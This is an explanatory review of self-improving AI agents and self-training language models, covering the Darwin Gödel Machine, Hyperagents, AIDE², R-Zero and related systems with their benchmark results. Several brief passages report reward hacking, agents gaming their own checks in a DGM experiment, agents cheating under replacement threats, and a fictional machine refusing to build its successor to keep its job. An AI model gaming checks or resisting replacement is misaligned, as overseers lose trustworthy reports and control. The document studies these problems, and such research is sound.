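# Self-modifying AI under broad access and pressure: does capability grow faster, and can the growth be foreseen?

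## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

A self-improving AI system changes its own program, its own training or the process that builds its successor, and performs better afterwards. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed such machines since the early 1960s, and in the 2020s programmers began to build working ones on top of large language models. Writers on catastrophic risk from AI claim that such a system will improve faster, and in ways nobody planned, if it has wide access to data and live environments and is under strong pressure from opponents, scarcity or changing demands. This claim combines several ideas, which are easier to separate by looking at a real system.

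*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a program that does programming work and can edit its own source code. A simple loop tests the current version on a fixed set of tasks and saves the score with a copy of the code. It then instructs the best version so far to read through the earlier attempts, pick one improvement and implement it. Then it tests the result. Robeyns and colleagues ran the loop for 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000.

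The main test was a set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. The first version of SICA solved 17% of them and the best version 53%. Some of the changes behind the gains were mundane. At first SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it wrote a tool that edits selected lines. In round 9 it wrote another that finds where a codebase defines a given name. Scores rose and fell between rounds, from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. SICA hardly improved on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, because one of its language models already scored 87% and 79% on them, respectively, by itself.

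### What can change, and who changes it

SICA consists of foundation models and a scaffold. A foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that other programs can call to read, reason and write code. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the models: its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ is the scaffold. SICA rewrote Σ and left θ unchanged.

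When a scaffold changes, the agent writes the edit itself, much as a programmer would, but it does not necessarily control what happens next. In SICA, an outer loop that people wrote ran the tests and selected the version to build on.

Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can usefully rewrite by hand, so a training algorithm adjusts them slightly to make some outputs more likely. The system itself contributes indirectly, and may invent the practice problems, write the worked answers or grade them. The survey describes this route as slower and more stable, and scaffold edits as faster and easier to undo.

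A system can also change the process that builds its successor, with a company's staff and its AI agents making the change together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase, while people still chose the goals. The word "self" fits this kind of change only loosely, because the model that did the work stays the same. An online post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls it the "easy" kind, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other AIs. The post reserves "hard" for a system that redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals.

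Most training of this sort uses reinforcement learning, in which the system makes attempts, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits much of the recent progress in code and mathematics to a version in which a program checks each answer. In self-play, the system trains against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Self-play produced superhuman players of chess and Go.

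The verifier is whatever scores an answer, or a whole modified system, to determine whether it is better. It can be a test suite, a proof checker or another model. A loop can only select for what its verifier measures, so researchers want a held-out test, which is a set of tasks that plays no part in the loop. SICA's 50 tasks were not held out, because the loop used them in every round to choose which version to build on. Some of the rise from 17% to 53% may therefore be a fit to those particular tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, warn that repeated tuning against a fixed test can have this effect, and they ran their own self-edited agent on two further benchmarks without adapting it to either.

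### Two kinds of pressure

The pressure in the claim is sometimes called a "high-level stressor", which is not an established technical term. It is useful if it means a condition that makes it harder for the whole system to succeed or keep operating, such as an opponent, a shortage, a shifting goal or a threat of replacement. A single hard question is not a stressor in this sense.

Some stressors create selection pressure, meaning that they determine which versions of a system survive, and this can change what later versions are able to do. In SICA, half of each version's score came from the tasks it solved, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. Each task had limits of $10 and 300 seconds, and running out of time halved the score. Under that formula, a version that solved every task just inside both limits would earn about 0.5, no more than a version that failed every task instantly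 and at no cost. Scarcity of money and time therefore shaped which code the next round started from.

An operator might tell a finished agent that a rival will replace it tomorrow unless it completes a task. The agent may then work longer, cut corners or cheat, but its code and weights do not change. This is situational pressure, which can change a system's behavior without changing its capabilities.

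People often confuse situational pressure with selection pressure, and treat a transcript of an agent behaving strangely under threat as evidence that threats make AI more capable. A simple check is to remove the stressor and test the system again on neutral tasks. If the difference disappears, the pressure was situational. The distinction can blur in practice, because a developer may train the next version on records of an agent's work under pressure, and the situational pressure then starts to act as selection pressure too.

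### Four claims in one

With these terms in hand, the claim splits into four parts.

1. Breadth. A system that can draw on more kinds of data, tasks, tools and live systems improves faster than one that can draw on fewer.
2. Pressure. A system under a stressor improves faster than the same system without it.
3. Compounding. Each gain makes later gains easier.
4. Unpredictability. Nobody can foresee, from earlier versions, which abilities will result.

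A test of breadth would give two copies of a system equal computing power and an equal number of rounds, with one copy working on many kinds of task and the other on few. If the narrow copy gains just as much on held-out tasks, the breadth claim is wrong, at least for that system. Computing power must be equal because a system with more data usually gets more of it too, and its effect could be mistaken for that of breadth. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of AI agents, which are typically many instances of one trained model, to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This gives a reason to expect breadth to help, but it is an analogy, not a measurement, and it supports only the weaker idea that a loop needs some variety, not that more variety makes capability grow faster.

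Testing the claim about pressure requires the same kind of comparison, between a copy of the system under pressure and a copy without it. The claim fails if the unpressured copy improves as much. It also fails if the pressured copy has learned only to beat one particular opponent or work within one particular budget, and has no advantage elsewhere.

Compounding is harder to identify. Evidence against it would be a series of rounds in which the gains stay level or shrink while human labour and computing power are held constant. SICA's record offers some evidence of this. Its score rose from 17% to 38% in the first four rounds, then took another ten to reach 53%. But one run on 50 tasks cannot settle much, and a percentage score has a ceiling, so a slowing score does not prove a slowing ability. A sharper test is to have the original version write the edits in place of its descendants. If it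 finds improvements as good as those of its supposedly better descendants, the gains are not compounding. There is some reason to suspect this, since skill at tasks is not the same as skill at self-improvement. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) recounts a finding from an earlier self-editing system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that an agent's current benchmark score does not always match its potential for further improvement.

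Correct forecasts, written down before a run and stating which abilities will appear and roughly when, would be evidence against the claim that growth is unpredictable. Surprise after a run is poor evidence for the claim, because often nobody tried to make a forecast.

Evidence for one of the four is not evidence for the others. For example, growth could be fast but easy to forecast, or slow but hard to forecast.

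### Good, Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky

The oldest version of the argument doesn't depend on broad access or pressure. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. He made the unpredictability claim only in an aside about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

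Good considered a case, taken from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine could design a better one, improvements might not keep coming at the same pace, let alone a rising one. The argument also needs what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis" in 2010: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. (*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects this and some thirty other formulations.) If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a cleverer designer may only just maintain the pace. *The Economics of Recursive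 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good directly and adds that the loop may also stall for lack of some other input. Both points are logically sound, so whether improvements compound has to be measured.

Good gave no mechanism, but *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an exact one in theory. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward expected over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part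 of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine left its code as it is, it would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore also show that rewriting now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber can call every accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so some good rewrites may be unprovable however long the machine searches. With real software the problem arises far sooner, because no one can prove that a new search tool will help a coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with coding tests. Unlike a proof from true axioms, a test can be wrong,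 since a change may pass it and still do harm elsewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. He made a much stronger claim about compounding than the bare argument supports. In a post of 1 December 2008, he argued that a process good at developing other processes, once turned on itself, should either "flatline, or FOOM" (his word for a sudden runaway). The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the chance of anything resembling human-scale progress as "unbelievably low". SICA did neither, but it is a poor test of the prediction because its loop changed only the scaffold, not the models that did the reasoning.

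### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The phrase has since spread, and people now use it to mean different things. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found agreement only on the core idea that a model's capabilities feed back into making better models. Some people, including Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, apply the phrase to any such feedback. Others apply it only when the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic instead requires that an AI system design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

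Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, distinguishing the two ends of this range. In the "maximalist" version, a system designs its successor alone, and in the "prosaic" one, AI companies see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) does not separate the two. It applies the term to AI that merely helps speed up AI research, and also reports Clark's prediction that by the end of 2028 a system will probably be able to build a better version of itself on request. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the most inclusive definition, which covers everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes gains that soon stop.

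So two people can agree on the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The computer scientist John Thickstun, in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. This counts as recursive self-improvement under the loose definition, but under Anthropic's definition it had not happened as of June 2026.

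Cunningham and colleagues dropped the phrase as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth in AI capabilities that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They distinguish this from automation, and from an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, in which capabilities would reach infinity in finite time. Automation concerns only who does the research, so a laboratory could hand all of its research to AI and still see progress slow down if good ideas became scarce fast enough.

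## How do AI agents rewrite their own programs, and how much do they gain?

SICA built each new version on the best one so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) appeared a month later. It also edits its own scaffold around frozen foundation models, but it keeps almost every version and can go back to any of them. Several later systems started from its design.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

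A run begins with one deliberately simple coding agent. It has a single prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each cycle then tries to add one more agent to an archive of all working versions so far.

The system starts by choosing a parent from the archive. Zhang and colleagues left this choice partly to chance. An agent's odds rise with its benchmark score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, write out a very similar rule. Each agent gets a weight

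w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))).

Here n is the number of working children, a is the agent's score, and m is the average score of the three best agents in the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to its weight, w. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.3 and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

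The DGM then diagnoses the parent by showing a foundation model the parent's code and the record of one benchmark task: the log of the attempt, the patch the parent wrote, the test results, and the hidden tests, which the parent could not see while it worked. It prompts the model to write a feature request for one change that would improve the agent's coding in general, rather than a fix for that particular task. People wrote this prompt, and the DGM cannot change it.

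The parent receives the request as an ordinary programming task, except that the code it has to change is its own. The edited code is the child.

The system then tests the child in stages to save money. The child first attempts ten tasks to check that it can still edit code, and if it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solved over 40% of these and ranked among the archive's top two went on to further tasks, for a total of 200. The system stores the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. It discards the rest because they could never edit themselves again.

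Weak versions are worth keeping because a change can lower the score now and lead to higher scores later. The ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench includes two dips, at cycles 4 and 56, where a child scored lower than its parent. A rule that rejected every drop would have ended that line. The archive also allows several attempts at the same idea, such as a finer-grained editing tool, and these attempts can differ greatly in how well they work.

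### What the DGM gained

After 80 cycles and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The other benchmark, Polyglot, is a collection of programming exercises in C++, Rust, Python and other languages. The score there rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. Because the starting agent did about equally well on both sets, this difference gives a rough idea of how much the search overfitted to its 50 tasks.

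Most of the changes would be familiar to any programmer. The agent learned to view a file by line range and to replace a chosen string instead of the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task, with a foundation model picking the best, and to look at earlier attempts before making another. The modified agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent the SWE-bench team had checked, but not as well as the best closed ones.

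The improvements carried over to other models. Zhang and colleagues put other models in the agent scaffold evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With o3-mini, the share of 200 tasks solved rose from 23% in the crude starting scaffold to 33% in the evolved one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 19% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold but much better in the evolved one, so a scaffold's value depends heavily on the model inside it.

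Agents transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the starting agent. This may be because a Polyglot task mostly needs new code in a single file, while a SWE-bench task may need edits across several, so the search on Polyglot was less likely to produce good editing tools.

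Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent wrote every edit, and its improved descendants only took the tests. Comparing this version with the full DGM directly tests whether gains compound. Its scores rose early and then levelled off, while the full DGM's kept rising. So in this run, at least, agents that were better at coding were also better at improving coding agents.

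Another version had no archive, and each working child replaced its parent whether or not it scored higher. One bad edit then hurt every later agent, and this version also fell behind. The result gives only limited support for archives, because the experiment did not test the obvious alternative of keeping only the best agent, as SICA did.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent with a high coding score is also good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by measuring, across finished searches, how well the scores that the DGM and SICA used to pick parents had predicted the best result among each agent's descendants. On a scale where 0 is no prediction and 1 is perfect prediction, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.29 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA, and on Polyglot it was 0.38 for the DGM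 and 0.27 for SICA.

Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), therefore rates an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests the whole clade has passed by the number it has taken. Suppose agent A passed 6 tests out of 10 and its children 9 out of 30, while agent B passed 4 out of 10 and its children 18 out of 30. The DGM's rule would favour A on score, but the HGM ranks B higher because B's clade passed 22 of 40 tests (55%) and A's passed 15 of 40 (38%).

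For each agent, the search draws a random number from a range centred near the pass rate of the agent's clade, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide when the clade has had few tests and narrow when it has had many. This method, called Thompson sampling, allows for the possibility that a clade with a high pass rate but few tests was lucky. As the budget runs down, the ranges narrow and the search concentrates on agents whose clades have the highest pass rates.

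The HGM also separates making agents from testing them. The DGM runs a block of tests on every new agent as soon as it is made, whereas the HGM runs one test at a time, on whichever agent looks most worth testing. An agent that fails its first few tests therefore soon stops using up the budget. The HGM makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

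The clade's pass rate predicted later success better than the measures used by SICA and the DGM, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Those correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. If every agent counts equally, the clade measure's lead on SWE-bench is small, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM, but its lead on Polyglot is larger than in the weighted results.

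Wang and colleagues then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40%, SICA's best agent 50%, the DGM's 53.3% and the HGM's 56.7%. The HGM used less than half as much processor time as the DGM (517 hours against 1,231), but its best agent solved only two more tasks. SICA's best agent solved only two fewer than the DGM's, even though SICA kept hitting an error after 360 tests. On this evidence, keeping a large archive has little advantage over keeping only the best version.

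A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, after removing the tasks that appear in both. It solved 40.1%, against 34.8% for the agent the run started from and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a well-known human-designed agent. All three used the same model. About five of the eight points gained therefore carried over to tasks the search had never used.

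### Building tools during the task

A DGM run on SWE-bench costs about $22,000, all spent before the agent does any useful work. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could instead improve itself while doing the job. They started from a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that can only run shell commands. Their only changes were to add instructions telling the agent it could write its own tools as small scripts, and a short message after each step prompting it to reflect on its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

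Many of the tools were simple, such as an editor that prints a warning if the text to be replaced is not in the file. The standard shell command fails silently, so an agent may carry on as if its edit had worked. Other tools were specific to one job. For a problem in a library catalogue, the agent wrote a reader for MARC, a file format for bibliographic records, to inspect the test files.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 77.4% of tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, while the same scaffold without the additions solved 74.2%. With three other models, the gain was between three and five points. In a smaller trial on 50 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the plain scaffold solved 62%, the version with instructions but no reminders 64%, and the full version 76%. The reminders seem to matter, but the 14-point gain is probably a chance result of the small sample, since the same model gained less than five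 points on all 500 tasks.

A weak model does worse when it can modify itself. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% because it failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Useful self-modification seems to require a fairly capable model.

Xia and colleagues also compared their agent with published results for the three systems that search in advance. On the same 60 tasks, their agent scored 65% without any search, while the HGM scored 56.7%. It discards its tools after each task, so every task starts from the same 100 lines of code. An agent can evidently gain from changing itself even when the gains don't carry over from one task to the next.

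### Hyperagents: editing the editor

In the DGM, a coding agent improves coding agents, so getting better at the task also means getting better at self-modification. This does not carry over to other fields, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. Even in coding, the DGM cannot change its whole improvement process, because its diagnosis prompt stays fixed.

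*Hyperagents* removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is one Python program with two parts. The task agent does the work that earns a score, such as grading an answer. The meta agent reads the archive and past results, then rewrites the program, including itself. The version in the experiments, DGM-Hyperagents, keeps the DGM's archive but replaces the elaborate diagnosis prompt with a single starting instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and the meta agent decides what to change.

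Zhang and colleagues used four domains:

- coding, on Polyglot
- paper review, where the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it
- robotics, where the agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move
- mathematics grading, where the agent marks solutions to Olympiad-level problems and the expert's mark is the right answer.

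Hyperagents did roughly as well in coding as the original DGM, even though only the DGM was designed for coding. The hyperagents' score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

Five runs of 100 rounds each covered paper review and robotics together. In paper review, the median test score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing hand-built reviewer. The first agent scored 0 because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so much of the gain came from learning the format. In robotics, the agents practised writing rewards that teach a robot to walk forward, then had to write one for a new goal, getting the robot's body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.06 to 0.37, slightly above the 0.35 for a reward that only measures height. The evolved agents' rewards nearly always taught the robot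 to jump, while rewards from a hand-adapted DGM often taught it only to stand tall.

Removing parts of the system lowered scores here too. When the original meta agent made all the edits, the median was 0 in paper review and 0.21 in robotics. Without an archive, the medians were 0 and 0.12. The unmodified DGM scored 0 in both. But when people rewrote its diagnosis prompt by hand for these tasks, it reached 0.59 and 0.35. The hyperagents roughly matched this customized DGM, and their lead over it was not statistically significant.

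### Moving a meta agent to a new subject

A rising score on paper review could mean that the task agent has become a better reviewer or that the meta agent has become better at producing improvements. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations by moving evolved hyperagents to mathematics grading, which had played no part in their evolution.

They froze the meta agent so that it could rewrite the task agent but not itself. They gave it 50 rounds and measured improvement@50, which is how far the best resulting grader, picked on a separate set of problems, outscored the starting grader. Then they varied which half of the hyperagent came from the earlier runs and which half was the original.

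| Half taken from the paper-review and robotics runs | Median gain in grading accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) |
| Task agent only | 0.10 (0.00–0.56) |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 (0.55–0.66) |
| Both | 0.63 (0.54–0.63) |

Pairing an evolved meta agent (the code that writes the edits) with the original task agent worked as well as using the complete evolved hyperagent. The original task agent contained nothing about reviewing or robots, so it could not have carried over any skill at those tasks. All runs started at zero and used the same foundation model and number of rounds, differing only in the meta agent. The evolved meta agent had therefore become better at making improvements. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in a similar test.

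The code offers a plausible explanation. The evolved meta agents had written themselves tools that are useful in any subject, including a tracker that logs every version's score and shows whether the trend is up or down, and a memory for conclusions. In one memory entry, an agent noted that version 55 reviewed papers accurately but too harshly and that version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining them.

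But the first mathematics grader also started at zero because of its output format. There are only four possible marks, so random guessing in the right format would score about 0.25, and some of the 0.62 must come from noticing and fixing the format. Doing so takes skill, since the original meta agent usually failed to do it in 50 rounds, but it is a more modest skill than the score suggests. When Zhang and colleagues started instead from ProofAutoGrader, a good grader that people had built, 200 rounds with an evolved meta agent raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

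The advantage also faded with time. After 200 rounds in which they could edit their meta agents, evolved hyperagents scored 0.64 in mathematics grading and fresh ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier experience helped them improve sooner, but there is little sign that it raised their final scores.

### AIDE² and the comparison with human tuning

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding comparison with humans. The paper comes from Weco AI, whose product is an agent that does research by repeatedly editing a piece of code and measuring the result. Weco's staff had spent two years improving that agent. The new system, AIDE², starts with a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco agent and tries to improve it automatically.

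AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on a set of research tasks, such as training a model or designing an algorithm, with a fixed dollar budget for each. It sees a public score as it works. In the outer loop, another agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. A rewrite is kept only if it raises the average score on private data, which the inner agent never sees. The fixed budget prevents a rewrite from succeeding by spending more, and the private data make it harder to succeed by exploiting quirks of the public score.

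In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which were kept. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-tuned agent's 0.749. Two other full runs kept two and four rewrites. The changes included a rule for switching strategy when progress stalls and a much shorter summary of past attempts. On some benchmarks the new prompts were about a fiftieth of the old length, which left more of the budget for experiments.

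The final agent also matched or beat the human-tuned one on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting, which the selection tasks didn't cover. This is the best evidence in the comparison, because selecting an agent on noisy grades tends to inflate the winner's score, while outside benchmarks avoid this bias. The 0.778 may also be inflated because one task's private scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a sensible repair, but it could raise the grade without improving the research.

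Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, which raises the measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. They had agents speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code in isolation, then put the code into real training programs to see whether the speed-up remained. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the human-tuned agent. With only 38 cases, the difference between the last agent and the human-tuned one is three cases.

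So an automatic search can find a scaffold at least as good as one that specialists built over two years. This does not show that eight days of AI work equals two years of human work, because the search relied on those two years of work from the start. It began from a human design, and the outer agent that wrote all 99 rewrites was the human-tuned agent, running on a stronger model than the agents it was rewriting. The search also did not have to keep its scaffold compatible with existing features, as a commercial product must. The resulting scaffold is so tangled that Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which parts make it perform well.

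In the main run, the improved agents made none of the improvements themselves. To test whether they would be better at it, Srikanth and colleagues took the best agent from the first 50 steps and made it the outer agent, the one that improves other agents. They compared it with the human-tuned outer agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-tuned one. The evolved agent reached that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

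This seems at odds with the results for the DGM and the hyperagents, where evolved editors clearly beat the original. The different starting points may explain why. The DGM's first agent had two crude tools, and the first hyperagent could barely submit an answer, so there was plenty of room for a better editor. AIDE² compared its evolved agent with a polished product. Self-improvement may quickly turn a poor improver into a decent one and then yield much smaller gains, but three runs on each side are too few to settle this.

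### What the systems cannot change

All of these agents edit themselves within limits that people set. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and control flow, and the meta agent's own method. They could not change the foundation model's weights, the tasks, the program that scores them, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents edit the parent rule as well. The researchers kept the rest fixed partly to keep runs comparable and partly for safety, since an agent that can edit its own scoring can easily give itself a high score. Agents can still game their own checks when they cannot edit the scorer, as some did in one DGM experiment.

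A fixed scorer also limits how much an agent can improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they describe as a long-term motivation for the work. They say it would first require changes that include a supply of new tasks that grows with the agent's abilities, and agents that can revise how the system selects and evaluates them.

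The frozen weights may limit the gains more than anything else. In tests by Xia and colleagues, replacing GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 3 Pro in the plain 100-line scaffold raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.8% to 74.2%. Letting Gemini build its own tools added another 3.2 points, less than a quarter of the gain from the better model. The DGM and HGM teams both name changes to the model itself as a next step. The DGM team left them out because training a foundation model takes so much computing power.

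## How do models train themselves, and why does the gain often stop?

Changing a model's weights takes a training run, which needs problems to practise on and a way to mark the answers. People usually supply both. In 2025 several research groups tried to have the model supply as much of both as possible.

These designs use ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the model also proposes the tasks or writes the training text. The updated model then repeats the process. The designs differ most in the verifier, which can be a computer running code, a vote among the model's own answers, or a test that people wrote.

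### Checking answers by running code

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model wrote small Python programs and then answered questions about them. Suppose it proposes a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item, with the input [3, 1, 2]. The system runs the program and gets [1, 3]. It can then make a puzzle by hiding the program, the input or the output.

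- With the output hidden, the model has to trace the program by hand and arrive at [1, 3].
- With the input hidden, it has to find a list that produces [1, 3]. The list [3, 1, 7] is as good an answer as the original, so the system runs the program on whatever the model answers and checks the result.
- With the program hidden, the model sees a few inputs and outputs and a short description. It has to write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

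The model receives rewards in two roles. As solver, it receives 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it receives 1 − r, where r is the share of several trial attempts that solve the task, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If two attempts in eight solve the list puzzle, r is 0.25 and the proposer receives 0.75. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for tasks the model solves only rarely.

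Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one trivial program that returns its own input, and gave it no problems or answers. The starting model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs.

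Larger models gained more. The model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, the one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tests resembling the practice tasks, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off.

Learning to set good tasks helped less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks and asking for something different. In this one set of runs, task variety apparently mattered more than skill at judging difficulty.

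### Checking answers by a vote

For most questions, no program can check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to train a model without such a program. It used two copies of the model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn.

The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which is treated as correct although nobody has checked it. If p is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven do and 1 when five do. It also falls when fewer than five agree, so the Challenger gains nothing by writing questions that the Solver cannot answer consistently at all. The system then keeps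 the questions on which three to seven answers agreed and trains the Solver to give the pseudo-label.

The table follows a model with 4 billion weights through four rounds. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with one model in both roles. Another AI model, Gemini, judged how many pseudo-labels were correct.

| Round | Two models: maths score | Two models: correct labels | One model: maths score | One model: correct labels |
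|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Over four-fifths of the gain with two models came in the first round, and the fourth round lost more than the second and third had added together. The single model peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model that writes its own questions is overconfident about the answers.

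The labels get worse because the design rewards the Challenger most for questions that split the Solver's answers, and a vote is least trustworthy on those questions. A vote can be right even when most attempts are wrong, provided the wrong answers are scattered. It fails when many attempts make the same mistake, and training then strengthens that mistake. With GPT-4o as the judge, label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. The other judge's figures are different but also fall. Chengsong Huang, the first author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for self-evolving models.

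### Writing training data for oneself

A model can also learn to write better study material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called SEAL that does this, and calls the study material "self-edits". In the main experiment, the model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, trains on them, and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

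An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and tests the copy. The self-edit whose copy does best becomes an example for the main model to imitate. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, so one round of 250 would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

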